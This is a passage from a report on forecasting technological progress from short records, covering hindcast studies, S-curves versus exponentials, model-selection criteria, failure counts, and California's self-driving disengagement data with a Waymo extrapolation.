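| 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 2.4 | Factor of 1.12 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 | Factor of 1.37 |
| 10 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 60 | Factor of 1.73 |

Future surprises (τ) and uncertainty about the trend (τ²/m) contribute equally to the squared error when τ = m, and uncertainty about the trend contributes more when the forecast extends further ahead than the record goes back. With five past changes, uncertainty about the trend accounts for a sixth of the squared error one year ahead, half five years ahead and two-thirds ten years ahead.

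A longer record reduces only the uncertainty about the trend. With 16 past changes, the sum for a ten-year forecast falls from 30 to about 16. Even with an endless record, it could not fall below 10, because future shocks would still occur.

The formula also assumes that progress is exponential and that only its rate is uncertain. If the true curve is flattening, the formula leaves out the extra error this causes.

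### The formula tested on 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond checked their formula against 6,391 hindcasts of up to 20 years for 53 technologies. Errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicted, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted, so a typical error was about 1.4 times as large.

They explain this by the tendency of shocks to come in runs, with one year of unusually fast progress often followed by another. They added a parameter for this tendency. A value of 0.63 matched the errors well at almost every horizon, but estimates from individual series averaged only about 0.25. The larger value may therefore also compensate for other faults in the model, such as not allowing for occasional changes in the trend.

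Their forecasts became more accurate as the record used for each one grew from 4 yearly changes to 16. If trends often changed pace, adding older data would eventually have made the forecasts worse. In the longer-range forecasts, progress tended to be slightly slower than predicted. This bias was not statistically significant up to 11 years ahead. There was some evidence for it beyond that, but fewer technologies had records long enough to test it. So the exponential trends held up well for about a decade and may have slowed slightly afterwards.

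Technologies that improved faster were also less predictable. Across the 53 technologies, K was roughly 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement, measured in natural logarithms. A technology that improves at a rate of 0.1 a year has a K of about 0.1, as in the table. At a rate of 0.5, close to that of transistors and memory chips, K is about 0.4. The cost should fall about 150-fold in ten years at that rate, but a ten-year forecast based on five past changes would typically be wrong by a factor of 9.

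METR's time horizon for language models, which doubled about every seven months, grew at a rate of about 1.2 a year. The fastest of the 53 technologies was DNA sequencing, at 0.84. If the relation between growth rate and forecast uncertainty holds at such speeds, forecasts of the time horizon are less certain than forecasts for any of these technologies, even with an equally long record.

### Why forecasts from time and from production fail together

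Lafond and colleagues applied the same approach to Wright's law, using 51 of these technologies. In their model, the yearly change in the logarithm of cost is −w times the change in the logarithm of cumulative production, plus a random shock. They compared its forecasts with those of the random walk based on time alone.

Wright's law had an advantage in the test because Lafond and colleagues gave it the true figures for future production, which a real forecaster would have to guess. It still performed only slightly better. When one forecast was too high, the other was usually too high by a similar amount.

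Both forecasts start from the same latest cost, and neither can predict shocks, so both will be too low if a shortage of raw materials doubles the price. They also project nearly the same decline, because cumulative production grows smoothly. Lafond and colleagues derived a formula for this smoothing. If production grows about 10% a year, the growth rate of cumulative production fluctuates only about 22% as much as that of yearly production.

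Forecasting from a trend over time uses almost the same information as forecasting from production, so agreement between the two methods adds little confidence.

The methods give different results when production is erratic, but Wright's law is not always better. Production of titanium sponge, the raw form of the metal, fluctuated widely. The yearly shocks to its cost had a standard deviation of 0.075 under Wright's law and 0.099 under the time trend. For hard disks the time trend did better, with a standard deviation of 0.314 compared with 0.364 under Wright's law.

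A change in the growth of production also affects how certain a forecast is. If production has grown steadily and then starts to grow twice as fast, any error in the estimate of w applies to twice as much growth, so the part of the squared error that comes from the trend becomes four times as large. A company's improvement therefore becomes harder to forecast when the company suddenly expands its fleet of cars.

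According to Lafond and colleagues, Alberth found in 2008 that experience curves were vastly better than time trends, which conflicts with their own result. Alberth measured horizons in doublings of cumulative production, while Lafond and colleagues measured them in years and used a different statistical model and different data. These differences may explain the conflict.

Even a production-based formula that forecasts well may overstate how much production lowers costs. Nordhaus (2009), in *The Perils of the Learning Model For Modeling Endogenous Technological Change*, argued that estimates of learning are generally too high, because statistics cannot separate learning from progress that would have happened anyway. For example, suppose production grows 10% a year and the true value of w is 0.2, so learning reduces the cost by 2% a year, while outside inventions reduce it by another 3%.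 An analyst who attributes the whole 5% to production will estimate w at 0.5.

This mistake does no harm while production keeps growing at 10% a year, because the analyst still correctly predicts that the cost will fall by 5% a year. If production growth doubles to 20%, the analyst will predict that the cost falls by 10% a year, but it will fall by only 7%. If production stopped growing, the analyst would predict too small a fall, because the forecast would leave out the progress from outside inventions.

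### Tests of S-curves

Studies of cost provide little evidence about ceilings, and researchers have tested S-curves mainly on performance and on the spread of technologies. In *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation*, Sood, James and colleagues (2012) used performance data for 25 technologies in lighting, computer memory, monitors, printers, data transfer and car batteries. For each year, they recorded the performance of the best product on sale, such as lumens per watt for lamps. They then withheld the last five years of data, up to 2009, and tried to forecast them.

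In their own model, called Step And Wait, performance stays flat for a while and then jumps. The model estimates the size of the next jump and the wait before it from the technology's own past and from the other technologies. The table shows the median error across technologies for six of the methods. In the last column, the models could also use facts such as the year a technology was introduced and how many others competed with it.

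| Method | Error from past performance alone | Error with the additional facts |
|---|---|---|
| Step And Wait | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| No change | 0.24 | Not applicable |
| Logistic | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| Bass, another S-curve | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| Gompertz | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Exponential | 0.45 | 0.30 |

In forecasts based only on past performance, the exponential did worse than every S-curve and worse than a forecast of no change. This counts against routinely using exponentials to forecast performance. Some of the technologies were more than a century old and may have largely stopped improving by the forecast period. S-curves can allow for such a slowdown, whereas an exponential projects the average past growth forward.

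With the additional facts, however, the exponential was about as accurate as the logistic curve. The S-curves' advantage may therefore have come from information about a technology's age and competition, which an analyst can supply in other ways.

A five-year test also favours a forecast of no change, because a technology that improves in jumps may not jump in that time. Over 20 years, the same forecast would miss several jumps. Sood and colleagues designed the winning model and tested it on a single period, so it still needs to be tested by other researchers on other data. But their records show that performance often improves in irregular steps, even where a smooth curve fits the long run.

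S-curves have done badly at forecasting when growth will end. In work reported in *Dynamic models for clean energy technology diffusion and improvement* (2025), Baumgärtner and three co-authors fitted logistic curves to the worldwide growth of wind and solar power, each time using data up to a different year between 2005 and 2019. The forecasts changed drastically with the cut-off year, and the predicted ceilings for solar capacity ranged from a sixth of current world capacity to values too large for their chart.

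Growth in wind power slowed between 2012 and 2019, and curves fitted in those years implied that it was nearing a ceiling. After 2020, wind power grew well beyond those predictions. This sensitivity to small irregularities is part of why METR did not fit a logistic curve to its time horizons.

Baumgärtner accepts that wind and solar power must level off eventually, but finds no reliable sign yet of when. A forecaster can therefore be certain that a ceiling exists without having a useful estimate of it. Baumgärtner recommends testing S-curve methods on many mature technologies whose outcomes are known. The tests should use only the data available in each technology's early years, when a forecast would have been useful.

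Some forecasts are more accurate when they include competition between technologies. Tsai and colleagues describe a hindcast in which a Lotka–Volterra model was more accurate than both logistic curves and Moore's law. Biologists developed this type of model for species that compete or prey on each other, and forecasters use it for technologies that help or hinder one another. In such a model, a technology's growth can slow because a rival displaces it, even if it has not reached its own limit.

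### Breaks in trend

A trend can also change abruptly. Farmer and Lafond, citing McNerney and colleagues, note that the construction cost of coal power plants in the United States fell for decades but began to rise around 1980. No smooth curve fitted to the earlier years would have predicted a reversal. Farmer and Lafond found several clear breaks in their own data, but concluded that breaks were not large or common enough to make forecasting useless. Their hindcasts include the errors these breaks caused, so the measured errors already allow for breaks of the usual size and frequency.

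Farmer and Lafond, like Nagy and colleagues, cite research which found that information technology improved faster than exponentially over long periods. Farmer and Lafond suggest that Moore's law may be a reasonable approximation only for spans of up to about 50 years. Most of their data series cover less than half that time, and over such short spans a gently accelerating curve looks almost straight on semi-log axes.

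By contrast, a short-term forecast for chips worked well. Tsai and colleagues report that researchers fitted Moore's law to the number of transistors on processors from 1970 to 2014 and forecast the next four years. All the actual values fell within the predicted range. Forecasting four years from a 44-year record is an easy test, however, because a change in trend has little time to have much effect.

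Forecasts can also underestimate progress across a whole group of technologies. Tsai and colleagues describe a 2021 comparison of expert opinion with models based on Moore's and Wright's laws for six energy technologies. All the methods tended to predict slower cost reductions than occurred. In Farmer and Lafond's broader data, long-range forecasts tended to be slightly too optimistic, so the direction of the error seems to depend on which technologies a study includes.

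### Which technologies the data leave out

All the large cost studies rely mainly on the same database, which reflects what earlier researchers found worth recording. Nagy and colleagues accepted a technology only if they could find at least ten consecutive years of both cost and production data, so they would have excluded a product that companies abandoned after four years of disappointing results.

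Farmer and Lafond then removed more of the disappointing cases by dropping the 13 of their 66 technologies that showed no statistically significant improvement. These included crude oil, petrol, maize and nuclear power. The cost of nuclear power rose by about 13% a year in their data. They also dropped Brazilian ethanol, which became about 5% cheaper each year on average, but the decline was so irregular that it could have been chance.

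This choice suits a study of how technologies improve, but it gives forecasters information they would not have had. An early forecaster of nuclear power's cost could not have known that it belonged among the 13. According to Farmer and Lafond, expert forecasts of its cost in the United States were too low by a factor of about three for several decades. The study's reported errors therefore apply to technologies that did improve and do not include the risk that a young technology will fail to improve at all, which a forecaster of self-driving cars in 2010 also had to consider.

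Lafond and colleagues warn that their sample is probably strongly biased, because its experience curves come from published research, which is more likely to cover products whose costs fell. They also kept only technologies with growing production, so their tests cannot show what happens to costs when an industry shrinks.

Chemicals make up a large part of the data. Many of the chemical series come from a book that the Boston Consulting Group published in 1972, so they end before the 1973 oil crisis, which raised the cost of the chemical industry's raw materials.

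Long series also count for more than short ones, because each additional year allows many more hindcasts. American milk has 79 years of data and supplies about a fifth of Farmer and Lafond's 6,391 forecasts. They found that giving every technology equal weight made no qualitative difference, and that the pattern of errors stayed the same when they removed a random half of the technologies. These checks show that no single product drives the results, but they cannot correct for failed technologies that are missing from the data, because a random half of a biased sample has the same bias.

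Nearly all the series measure cost or price, which may improve differently from reliability. Buying materials in bulk can make a product cheaper, but it does not help a car deal with a rare situation on the road. Costs also leave out improvements in quality. Television sets became much better as well as cheaper, so their price understates their progress. Lafond and colleagues include two series that measure performance, one for milk and one for cars. The car series measures experience by distance driven, but no series in these studies tracks how a machine's failure rate changes as the machine gains experience.

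Nagy and colleagues say that their database has too few cases of non-exponential production to distinguish Wright's law from Moore's.

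## What a short series can and cannot show

The series that Farmer and Lafond pooled are typically short, often with only 15 or 20 points. A forecaster of self-driving or language models rarely has more than that and may have only five or six. How much the forecaster can learn from these points depends on which curves they are comparing, how large the measurement errors are and which part of the curve the data cover.

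### A ceiling stays hidden until about the midpoint

With its ceiling now written as L, a logistic curve is y = L/(1 + c·e^(−r·t)). While y is small, the 1 in the denominator hardly matters, and the curve is close to the exponential E = (L/c)·e^(r·t). The exact relation between the two follows in three steps:

1. From the definition of E, c·e^(−r·t) equals L/E. So y = L/(1 + L/E) = E·L/(E + L).
2. Dividing by L gives y/L = E/(E + L), and therefore 1 − y/L = L/(E + L).
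3. Putting this into the first line gives y = E·(1 − y/L).

The logistic curve therefore equals its early exponential multiplied by the fraction of the ceiling still left. It is 10% below the exponential when it reaches a tenth of the ceiling, 25% below at a quarter and 50% below at the midpoint. If each measurement could be wrong by a factor of two, the gap is smaller than the possible error until the curve reaches the midpoint.

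In practice the ceiling is even harder to see, because the forecaster has to estimate E from the same data. The next table shows logistic growth that starts by doubling every year and has a ceiling of 100. The last column shows an exponential fitted to the logarithms of the logistic values for years 0 to 6.

| Year | Early exponential | Logistic | Exponential fitted to years 0–6 |
|---|---|---|---|
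| 0 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 5.9 | 5.6 |
| 4 | 25 | 20 | 18 |
| 6 | 100 | 50 | 58 |
| 9 | 800 | 89 | 341 |

The fitted exponential accounts for the slowdown with a doubling time of 14 months instead of 12. It stays within 17% of all seven values, even though growth has reached the midpoint by the last one. Three years later, it is almost four times too high.

*Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits* (Modis and Debecker, 1994) derived a rule of thumb from about 35,000 fits to simulated data. If the data cover at least half of the S-curve and each point is accurate to better than 10%, the estimated ceiling is within 20% of the true one with 90% confidence. *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* (Modis, 2007) gives the confidence as 95%. Few records of a young technology are accurate to better than 10%, and a forecaster can't confirm that the data cover half of the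 curve without already knowing the ceiling.

Modis warns that fitting programs tend to put the ceiling too low, especially when the data are noisy. Modis suggests fitting the data several times with different weights and keeping the highest reasonable ceiling. Even with this correction, Modis's forecast of the number of American Nobel laureates was 18% too low ten years later. Modis rightly points out that this was within the expected error, but choosing among several fits by judgement makes a method hard for others to test.

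Fitted midpoints have a similar bias. In *Sigmoids behaving badly*, Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021) simulated an outbreak and repeatedly fitted a logistic curve to it as it spread. Until the real midpoint arrived, the fitted midpoint tended to fall close to the date of the forecast. They see the same pattern in decades of predictions that world oil production was about to peak, while production kept rising. So a fit that puts the midpoint near today's date is weak evidence that growth has begun to slow.

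Even perfect measurements may not help. Three exact values determine a logistic curve, but only if the process is logistic. Sandberg and colleagues describe a quantity whose growth rate stays constant until it reaches half of its ceiling and then declines. Two such curves with different ceilings are identical until the lower one is halfway up, so no amount of earlier data could distinguish them. A logistic fit would still produce a ceiling, but with what they call "spurious certainty." Real processes can behave this way when the first users differ from later ones. For example, demand from early riders of driverless taxis may reveal little about how many other people will want to use them.

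### Epidemic peaks

Epidemiologists have daily data and well-understood mechanisms, and they still struggle to predict when growth will end. In *The turning point and end of an expanding epidemic*, Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020) modelled Covid-19 in Spain, with people moving into and out of lockdown. They fitted the model to active cases from March 1 to March 29. It matched those weeks well, but its 95% range for the following weeks stretched from a flattening curve to continued exponential growth. The model gave a 26% probability that the lockdown would produce a peak. The peak came around April 18, but this does not prove the forecast wrong, because Spain closed all non-essential businesses on March 30, the day after the data ended.

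Castro and colleagues then repeated the exercise with complete, error-free data they generated from the model. The range of possible futures was still wide, and adding more days of data didn't always narrow it. In their model, a curve that bends downwards may be approaching a peak, or it may only be moving from a fast exponential to a slower one. A technology's growth can also slow in this way without nearing a ceiling.

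Knowledge from outside the series can help. *Simple framework for real-time forecast in a data-limited situation* examines the 2015 and 2016 Zika outbreaks in Brazil, where projections of the epidemic's final size stabilized only after the data ran slightly past the turning point. But the mosquitoes that spread Zika become scarce from May each year, so the turning point probably had to come before then. With an assumed turning point close to the real one, the projections also approached the right size. Similarly, the share of faulty questions in an AI benchmark gives a better estimate of the ceiling than early scores do.

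Early data are much better for estimating the growth rate than the ceiling. *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021) uses simulated logistic data to compare measurements from different stages of growth. Early and middle measurements gave tighter estimates of the growth rate and starting value than the same number of points spread over the whole curve, but they left an extremely wide range of possible values for the ceiling.

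### Whether doubling times lengthen

A power law has no ceiling, so a forecaster has to look for a gradual slowdown instead. At any moment, the doubling time is ln(2), or 0.69, divided by the relative growth rate. Under y = a·t^k the growth rate is k/t, so the doubling time is t·ln(2)/k. It is proportional to the age of the project and therefore doubles between year 5 and year 10. With k = 2, it rises from 1.7 to 3.5 years. Each of the main curves has its own pattern:

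| Curve | Doubling time at time t | Pattern over time |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | d | Constant |
| Power law | t·ln(2)/k | Lengthens by the same amount every year |
| Logistic | ln(2)/(r·(1 − y/L)) | Nearly constant, then lengthens ever faster |
| Faster than exponential | (T − t)·ln(2)/m | Shrinks by the same amount every year |

The practical test for slower-than-exponential growth is to estimate the doubling time in successive periods and check whether it lengthens. The record must be long relative to the project's age. Suppose the true trend is y = t², where t is the project's age in years. If the data cover years 5 to 10, an exponential through the first and last points is never more than 13% away from the true curve. If the data begin in year 1, the two curves differ by more than a factor of three in the middle. The earliest measurements are therefore the most useful for recognising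 a power law, but for a new technology they are often missing or unreliable.

An uncertain starting date weakens the test further. If the relevant work began 20 years before the project's official start, the doubling time is proportional to t + 20, where t is the number of years since the official start. The doubling time then lengthens by only a fifth between year 5 and year 10, which is hard to distinguish from no change.

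Epidemiologists have a more formal way to test whether growth is exponential. *Parameter uncertainty in dynamical models* (2026) describes a model in which a quantity y grows by r·y^p per unit of time. Growth is exponential if p = 1. If p is between 0 and 1, growth is slower and eventually follows a power law, t^k, with k = 1/(1 − p). An analyst estimates p and checks whether the plausible range includes 1. The estimate has to be precise because k rises quickly as p approaches 1. A p of 0.5 corresponds to t², 0.8 to t⁵ and 0.9 to t¹⁰.

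A measurement error can easily look like a slowdown. Suppose a quantity doubles every year, so its true values at two-year intervals are 1, 4 and 16, but the middle one is measured as 6. The doubling time then appears to lengthen from 9 months to 17. The same error makes growth look faster in the first period and slower in the second, so it is safer to compare periods that do not share a measurement.

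Real shocks can have the same effect even when the measurements are perfect. In Farmer and Lafond's data, a technology that improved at a rate of 0.5 a year had yearly shocks of about 0.4. With shocks of that size, the average rates in the two halves of a ten-year series would typically differ by 0.25 through luck alone. If the first half happened to be faster, the doubling time would seem to lengthen from 1.1 to 1.9 years even though the underlying trend was exponential.

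### Errors on the raw scale and on the log scale

Most fitting methods choose the curve with the smallest sum of squared errors. An error can be the difference between the actual and fitted values (the raw scale) or between their logarithms (the log scale). On the log scale, being wrong by a given ratio counts equally at every point. The choice of scale can determine which curve fits a growing quantity best.

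An invented series has the values 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 24 in years 1 to 6. It doubles every year until year 5, then grows by only 50% in year 6. The table compares an exponential with a power law, each fitted separately on both scales. The log errors are in doublings.

| Curve | Squared error on the log scale | Squared error on the raw scale | Year 10 forecast, log fit | Year 10 forecast, raw fit |
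|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 0.08 | 5.0 | about 370 | about 230 |
| Power law | 0.72 | 1.9 | about 50 | about 90 |

The exponential fits much better on the log scale, but the power law fits better on the raw scale. A 10% error in year 6 adds 5.8 to the raw sum of squares, while a 100% error in year 1 adds 1. The raw fit therefore depends almost entirely on the last few points, where growth slowed. The log fit gives the four earlier doublings as much weight as those last points.

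The log scale is suitable when measurements are typically wrong by a certain percentage, and the raw scale when they are wrong by a fixed amount. Castro and colleagues fitted their epidemic data on the log scale because a linear scale would have given too much weight to later days. But a fit on the log scale gives a tiny early value as much weight as a later one, even if the early value came from a handful of trials. When an analyst knows the uncertainty of each point, it is best to give the less certain points less weight.

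Comparing curves fitted on different scales is also misleading. Ge and colleagues fitted an S-curve to METR's time horizons and got a mean squared error of 27 on the raw scale, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. But METR had fitted its curve to the logarithms of the time horizons, and Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the two are not directly comparable.

### Counting rare failures

A failure rate is calculated from a count of failures, and small counts vary a lot by chance. If failures occur independently, there is a 2.5% chance of seeing ten or more when the expected number is 4.8, and the same chance of seeing ten or fewer when it is 18.4. A count of 10 is therefore compatible with an expected number of about 5 to 18, at the usual 95% level.

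| Failures counted | Compatible expected number | Highest divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 3.7 | No limit |
| 3 | 0.6 to 8.8 | 14 |
| 10 | 4.8 to 18.4 | 3.8 |
| 30 | 20 to 43 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 81 to 122 | 1.5 |

As a machine improves, it fails less often, so the most recent points rest on the fewest failures and are the least certain. Suppose a company's cars drive 100,000 miles every year and fail 80, 40, 20, 10 and 5 times in successive years. The last count suggests 20,000 miles per failure, but the true figure could be anywhere from 8,600 to 62,000. The drop from 10 failures to 5 is also weak evidence of progress. If the failure rate had not changed, 15 failures over those two years would still split 10 to 5, or more favourably, about 15% of the time.

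If the fleet's mileage had doubled every year instead, the company would have counted about 80 failures each year while its failure rate halved. Each count would be compatible with an expected count of 63 to 100, a range narrow enough to follow the trend. The counting error depends on the number of failures, not directly on mileage.

These ranges are too narrow if failures come in clusters. A single software fault might cause six failures in one afternoon, which give little more information about the long-run rate than one would. A year with no failures can't be plotted on a log scale, because zero has no logarithm, and leaving it out removes one of the best results. Modeling each year's expected failure count directly, based on the miles driven, avoids this problem.

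### Records and starting dates

Many technology charts show only record-setting results. Such a series can never fall, and a lucky measurement stays in it permanently. Suppose each test result has a typical error of 20%. The best of two equally good systems will appear, on average, about 12% better than it is, and the best of ten about 36% better. If the number of systems tested grows from two to ten a year, the record rises by a fifth without any real improvement.

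Plotting only records also hides a plateau. When progress stops, no new record appears, so the chart ends at the last one and a line through the records still looks straight. An analyst can avoid this by recording the best available performance at regular intervals, as Sood and colleagues did for lamps and printers, so that years without progress appear as flat stretches.

The starting date matters in a similar way. In the invented series, an exponential fitted to the logarithms of all six points gives about 370 for year 10, but one fitted to only the last three gives about 230. There may be good reasons to drop early data, such as a change in the test or in the technology. But an analyst who tries several starting dates and reports the one with the most striking result will find a change of pace in many series that have none. Showing the result for every reasonable starting date makes such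 choices visible.

### AIC and BIC with few points

To guard against overfitting, statisticians use criteria that add a penalty for each constant, and the curve with the lowest score wins. Two common ones are the Akaike information criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC). For least-squares fits they are

AIC = n·ln(S/n) + 2·j

BIC = n·ln(S/n) + j·ln(n)

Here n is the number of points, S is the sum of squared errors and j is the number of estimated constants, including the size of the errors. An exponential therefore has j = 3 and a logistic curve has j = 4.

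Burnham and Anderson (2004), in *Multimodel Inference*, recommend a corrected version, AICc, unless there are more than about 40 points per constant. AICc adds 2·j·(j + 1)/(n − j − 1). An exponential would need over 120 points to do without the correction, so short series always need it. The table shows how much adding a ceiling to an exponential must reduce the squared error before the logistic curve scores better on each criterion.

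| Points | AIC | BIC | AICc |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 28% | 26% | 99% |
| 10 | 18% | 21% | 45% |
| 15 | 12% | 17% | 22% |
| 20 | 10% | 14% | 15% |

With six points, a logistic curve will almost never have the best AICc, even if the process is logistic. A better score for the exponential then shows only that there are too few data to estimate a ceiling. Burnham and Anderson regard all models as approximations, and the best one depends on how much data there is.

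An exponential and a power law with a known starting date have the same number of constants, so their penalties cancel and the difference between their scores is n times the logarithm of the ratio of their squared errors. According to Burnham and Anderson's rough guide, a model within 2 points of the best has substantial support, one that trails by 4 to 7 has considerably less, and one that trails by more than 10 has essentially none. In the invented series, the power law trails by 13 on the log scale, while the exponential trails by 6 on the raw scale. Both results look convincing, but they contradict each other because each depends on a different assumption about the errors.

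The assumptions about errors can also be compared. Adding twice the sum of the natural logarithms of the data to a score calculated on the natural-log scale makes it comparable with a raw-scale score. The exponential with percentage errors then leads the power law with fixed errors by only about 3 points, so neither can be ruled out.

These scores also assume that the errors are independent. If shocks accumulate, as in Farmer and Lafond's random walk, a series can drift away from a straight line for years by chance, and the criteria may favor a curve when the underlying trend has no bend. Statistical tests can check whether shocks persist, but Farmer and Lafond found most of their series much too short for such tests. Sandberg and colleagues cite a 1998 study by Meade and Islam, which simulated data from known curves and found that fit alone was a poor guide to which curve had produced the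 data.

### Hindcasts on one series

Suppose an analyst has 15 yearly points, needs at least five to fit a curve and wants to check forecasts up to five years ahead. A hindcast could use any of six cut-off dates. But only two five-year forecast periods fit into the ten years after the first five points without overlapping, so the analyst has about two independent tests.

The invented series shows that two withheld points may not be enough to tell which curve predicts better. Fitted on the raw scale to the first four values, the exponential predicts 16 and 32 for years 5 and 6, and the power law predicts 12 and 18. The actual values were 16 and 24. The exponential was closer overall by ratios, but the power law was closer by raw differences.

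A hindcast also can't test for a ceiling that growth has not yet approached. An exponential fitted to the data up to year 2 in this section's first table forecasts year 4 quite well, but that success gives no information about year 9.

### A procedure for short series

An analyst can reduce these problems by making most of the choices before looking at the results:

1. Fix the measure, the starting date and the rule for including points. Modis fitted S-curves to Microsoft's quarterly revenue and to its cumulative revenue and got dramatically different forecasts, so the choice needs a reason.
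2. List a few rival curves that have some justification, including one that slows down without a ceiling and one that levels off. Burnham and Anderson have seen analysts fit over a million models to as few as 60 to 200 observations, which they consider unreasonable.
3. Estimate the uncertainty of each point, and fit all the curves on the scale that suits the errors. If the right scale is unclear, use both and report whether the winner changes.
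4. Compare doubling times in separate periods, and check whether a steady trend with the same errors could produce the difference by chance.
5. Hindcast from every possible cut-off date, and report how far ahead the tests reach and how many are independent.
6. Discard only the curves that clearly fail, and publish the forecasts from all the others, as *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026) does for AI time horizons.

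A measurement in year 7 would be the most useful for choosing between the surviving curves. In the invented series, the exponential fitted on the log scale predicts 53 for that year, and the power law fitted on the raw scale predicts 36. A single measurement accurate to 10% would probably show which forecast is closer. For year 10 the forecasts are about 370 and 90, so a planner who needs a figure for that year would do well to wait for the year 7 result or prepare for both.

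## Disengagement reports from California

In 2014 California began requiring companies that test self-driving cars on its public roads to report how often the cars leave autonomous mode. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has published these disengagement reports every year. The February 2026 report extended the series to eleven years, which is long enough to check a forecast based on the first few reports.

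### What companies had to report

Companies had to report technical failures and times when the safety driver, who sits behind the wheel during tests, took over for safety. Each annual report covered the twelve months to the end of November. The reports give the location and cause of each disengagement and the miles each car drove every month, according to Hong, Min and colleagues (2021), who analysed the data in *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data*. The reports give exact dates only from December 2017.

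The reports left out a lot of driving. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026) lists the exclusions, which include simulation, private roads, tests in other states and systems that need constant human supervision. The most important exclusion is commercial service. Companies test under one permit and serve the public under another, called a deployment permit, and the reports covered only test driving. As Waymo's driverless taxi service grew, the driving the company trusted most dropped out of the data. According to LegiPlex, a 2024 bill would have required companies to report disengagements in commercial service too. LegiScan's *Assembly Bill No. 3061* (2024) records that the governor vetoed it that September.

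Tests without a safety driver did count, but nobody in those cars could take over. Juliussen notes in *California DMV Disengagement Report 2023* (2024) that such cars disengage only because of hardware or software problems, and that companies report few cases. More than a third of all test miles in 2023 were driverless.

### Who decided what counted

Each company decided for itself which events met the definition. Suppose a safety driver takes over because the car seems about to make a mistake, and a simulation later shows that the car would have handled the situation well. The Robot Report's *Autonomous vehicles drove more than 9M miles in California in 2023* (2024) says that some companies might report this case and others might not.

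Such cases are common because companies train safety drivers to take over whenever they feel uncomfortable. Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019) describes how Waymo replays each takeover in a simulator to see what the car would have done. The simulated outcome can range from nothing unusual to a fatal crash. The software also disengages itself when an internal check fails, often when there is no danger.

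Even the state's descriptions of the rule differ. The 2026 announcement refers to takeovers "due to a technology failure or other concern." But the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, which explains the state's new rules, says that companies had to report any deactivation of autonomous mode, including routine and precautionary ones. A company that switched from the broad reading to the narrow one would appear to improve even if its cars hadn't changed.

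Companies' counts differed widely in the 2023 reports. Apple reported 3,194 of that year's 6,570 disengagements, or one every 142 miles. Cruise, General Motors' self-driving company, reported none in over 2.6 million test miles, although the state suspended its permits that October.

### New rules in 2026

California has dropped the measure. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced the new rules on April 28, 2026. The agency had accepted the industry's argument that disengagements often happen for routine reasons and, of the measures it considered, have the weakest link to safety. The table shows the main replacements, from California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026).

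| Measure | Tests with a driver | Tests without a driver | Commercial service |
|---|---|---|---|
| System failures that lead a human to take over | Monthly | Not required | Quarterly, if the car relies on a human as backup |
| Immobilized driverless cars | Not applicable | Monthly | Quarterly |
| Hard braking | Monthly | Monthly | Not required |
| Miles driven | Monthly | Monthly | Quarterly |

Companies must also report collisions under all three kinds of permit. Monthly reporting began on August 26, 2026, and the first quarterly reports were due by September 30.

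A system failure is a malfunction or degradation that prevents the software from driving reliably. This category is narrower than disengagements, so a chart that joined the two series would show a sudden improvement in 2026. It is less clear whether the term covers a car that works as designed but makes a poor decision.

The new data have the advantages, for studying trends, that they include commercial service and use a fixed definition of hard braking. A company must report any braking harder than 5 metres per second squared that lasts at least half a second and slows the car by at least 3 metres per second, on roads with a speed limit of 35 miles per hour or more. This definition leaves less room for judgement than a driver's decision to take over. But the new series have just begun, so the disengagement reports are still the only long record.

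### The figures for Waymo and its rivals

The table shows Waymo's miles per disengagement for eight of the eleven years. Waymo's *Accelerating the pace of learning* gives the first two figures and Robohub the next two. *Cruise, Waymo lead way in Calif. autonomous vehicle testing* (Crowe, 2021) gives the figure for 2020, and The Robot Report gives the one for 2023. The latest figure is from *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go*, a press release by the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog, which used the state's data.

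| Year to November | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 341 | about 1,250 |
| 2016 | 124 | 5,128 |
| 2017 | – | about 5,600 |
| 2018 | about 113 | about 11,000 |
| 2019 | about 111 | about 13,000 |
| 2020 | – | 29,945 |
| 2023 | 212 | 17,311 |
| 2025 | 174 | 19,234 |

The 2019 figure is a two-year total minus the 2018 figure. Hong and colleagues counted 224 disengagements in 2.71 million miles over 2018 and 2019 combined. Automotive Fleet reports 0.09 disengagements per 1,000 miles over 1.26 million miles for 2018, which leaves about 111 disengagements in 1.45 million miles for 2019.

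The table has no data for 2021, 2022 or 2024, so it cannot show exactly when the figure peaked. For 2024, Consumer Watchdog reports only that Waymo's rate was worse than in 2025.

The 2023 figure counts only miles with a safety driver. Including Waymo's 1.2 million driverless test miles would raise it from 17,311 to 22,919 miles per disengagement. Consumer Watchdog does not separate the two kinds of miles for 2025, so the last two figures may not be strictly comparable. The rise between them could also be due to chance, since the disengagement counts, 212 and 174, are each uncertain by about 15%.

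Other companies' figures are even less regular:

| Company | 2018–2019 | 2020 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise | 8,300 | 28,520 | None reported | – | – |
| Zoox | 1,700 | – | 177,602 | Below 60,682 | 60,682 |
| Nuro | – | – | – | 2,044 | 646 |

The DMV warns that the reports are not designed for comparing companies. Taken at face value, these numbers would make Zoox, a robotaxi developer that tested in downtown San Francisco, three times as reliable as Waymo in 2025. But Zoox's 2023 figure is based on only four disengagements, and The Robot Report points out that Waymo had the larger and more varied service area that year.

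### Extrapolating from the first four reports

By early 2019, a forecaster had Waymo's figures for miles per disengagement from 2015 to 2018. An exponential through the first and last figures doubles every 11.5 months and reaches about 1.7 million miles per disengagement by 2025. A least-squares fit to the logarithms of all four gives a doubling time of 12.6 months and a 2025 forecast of 1.2 million. Waymo reported 19,234 miles per disengagement for 2025.

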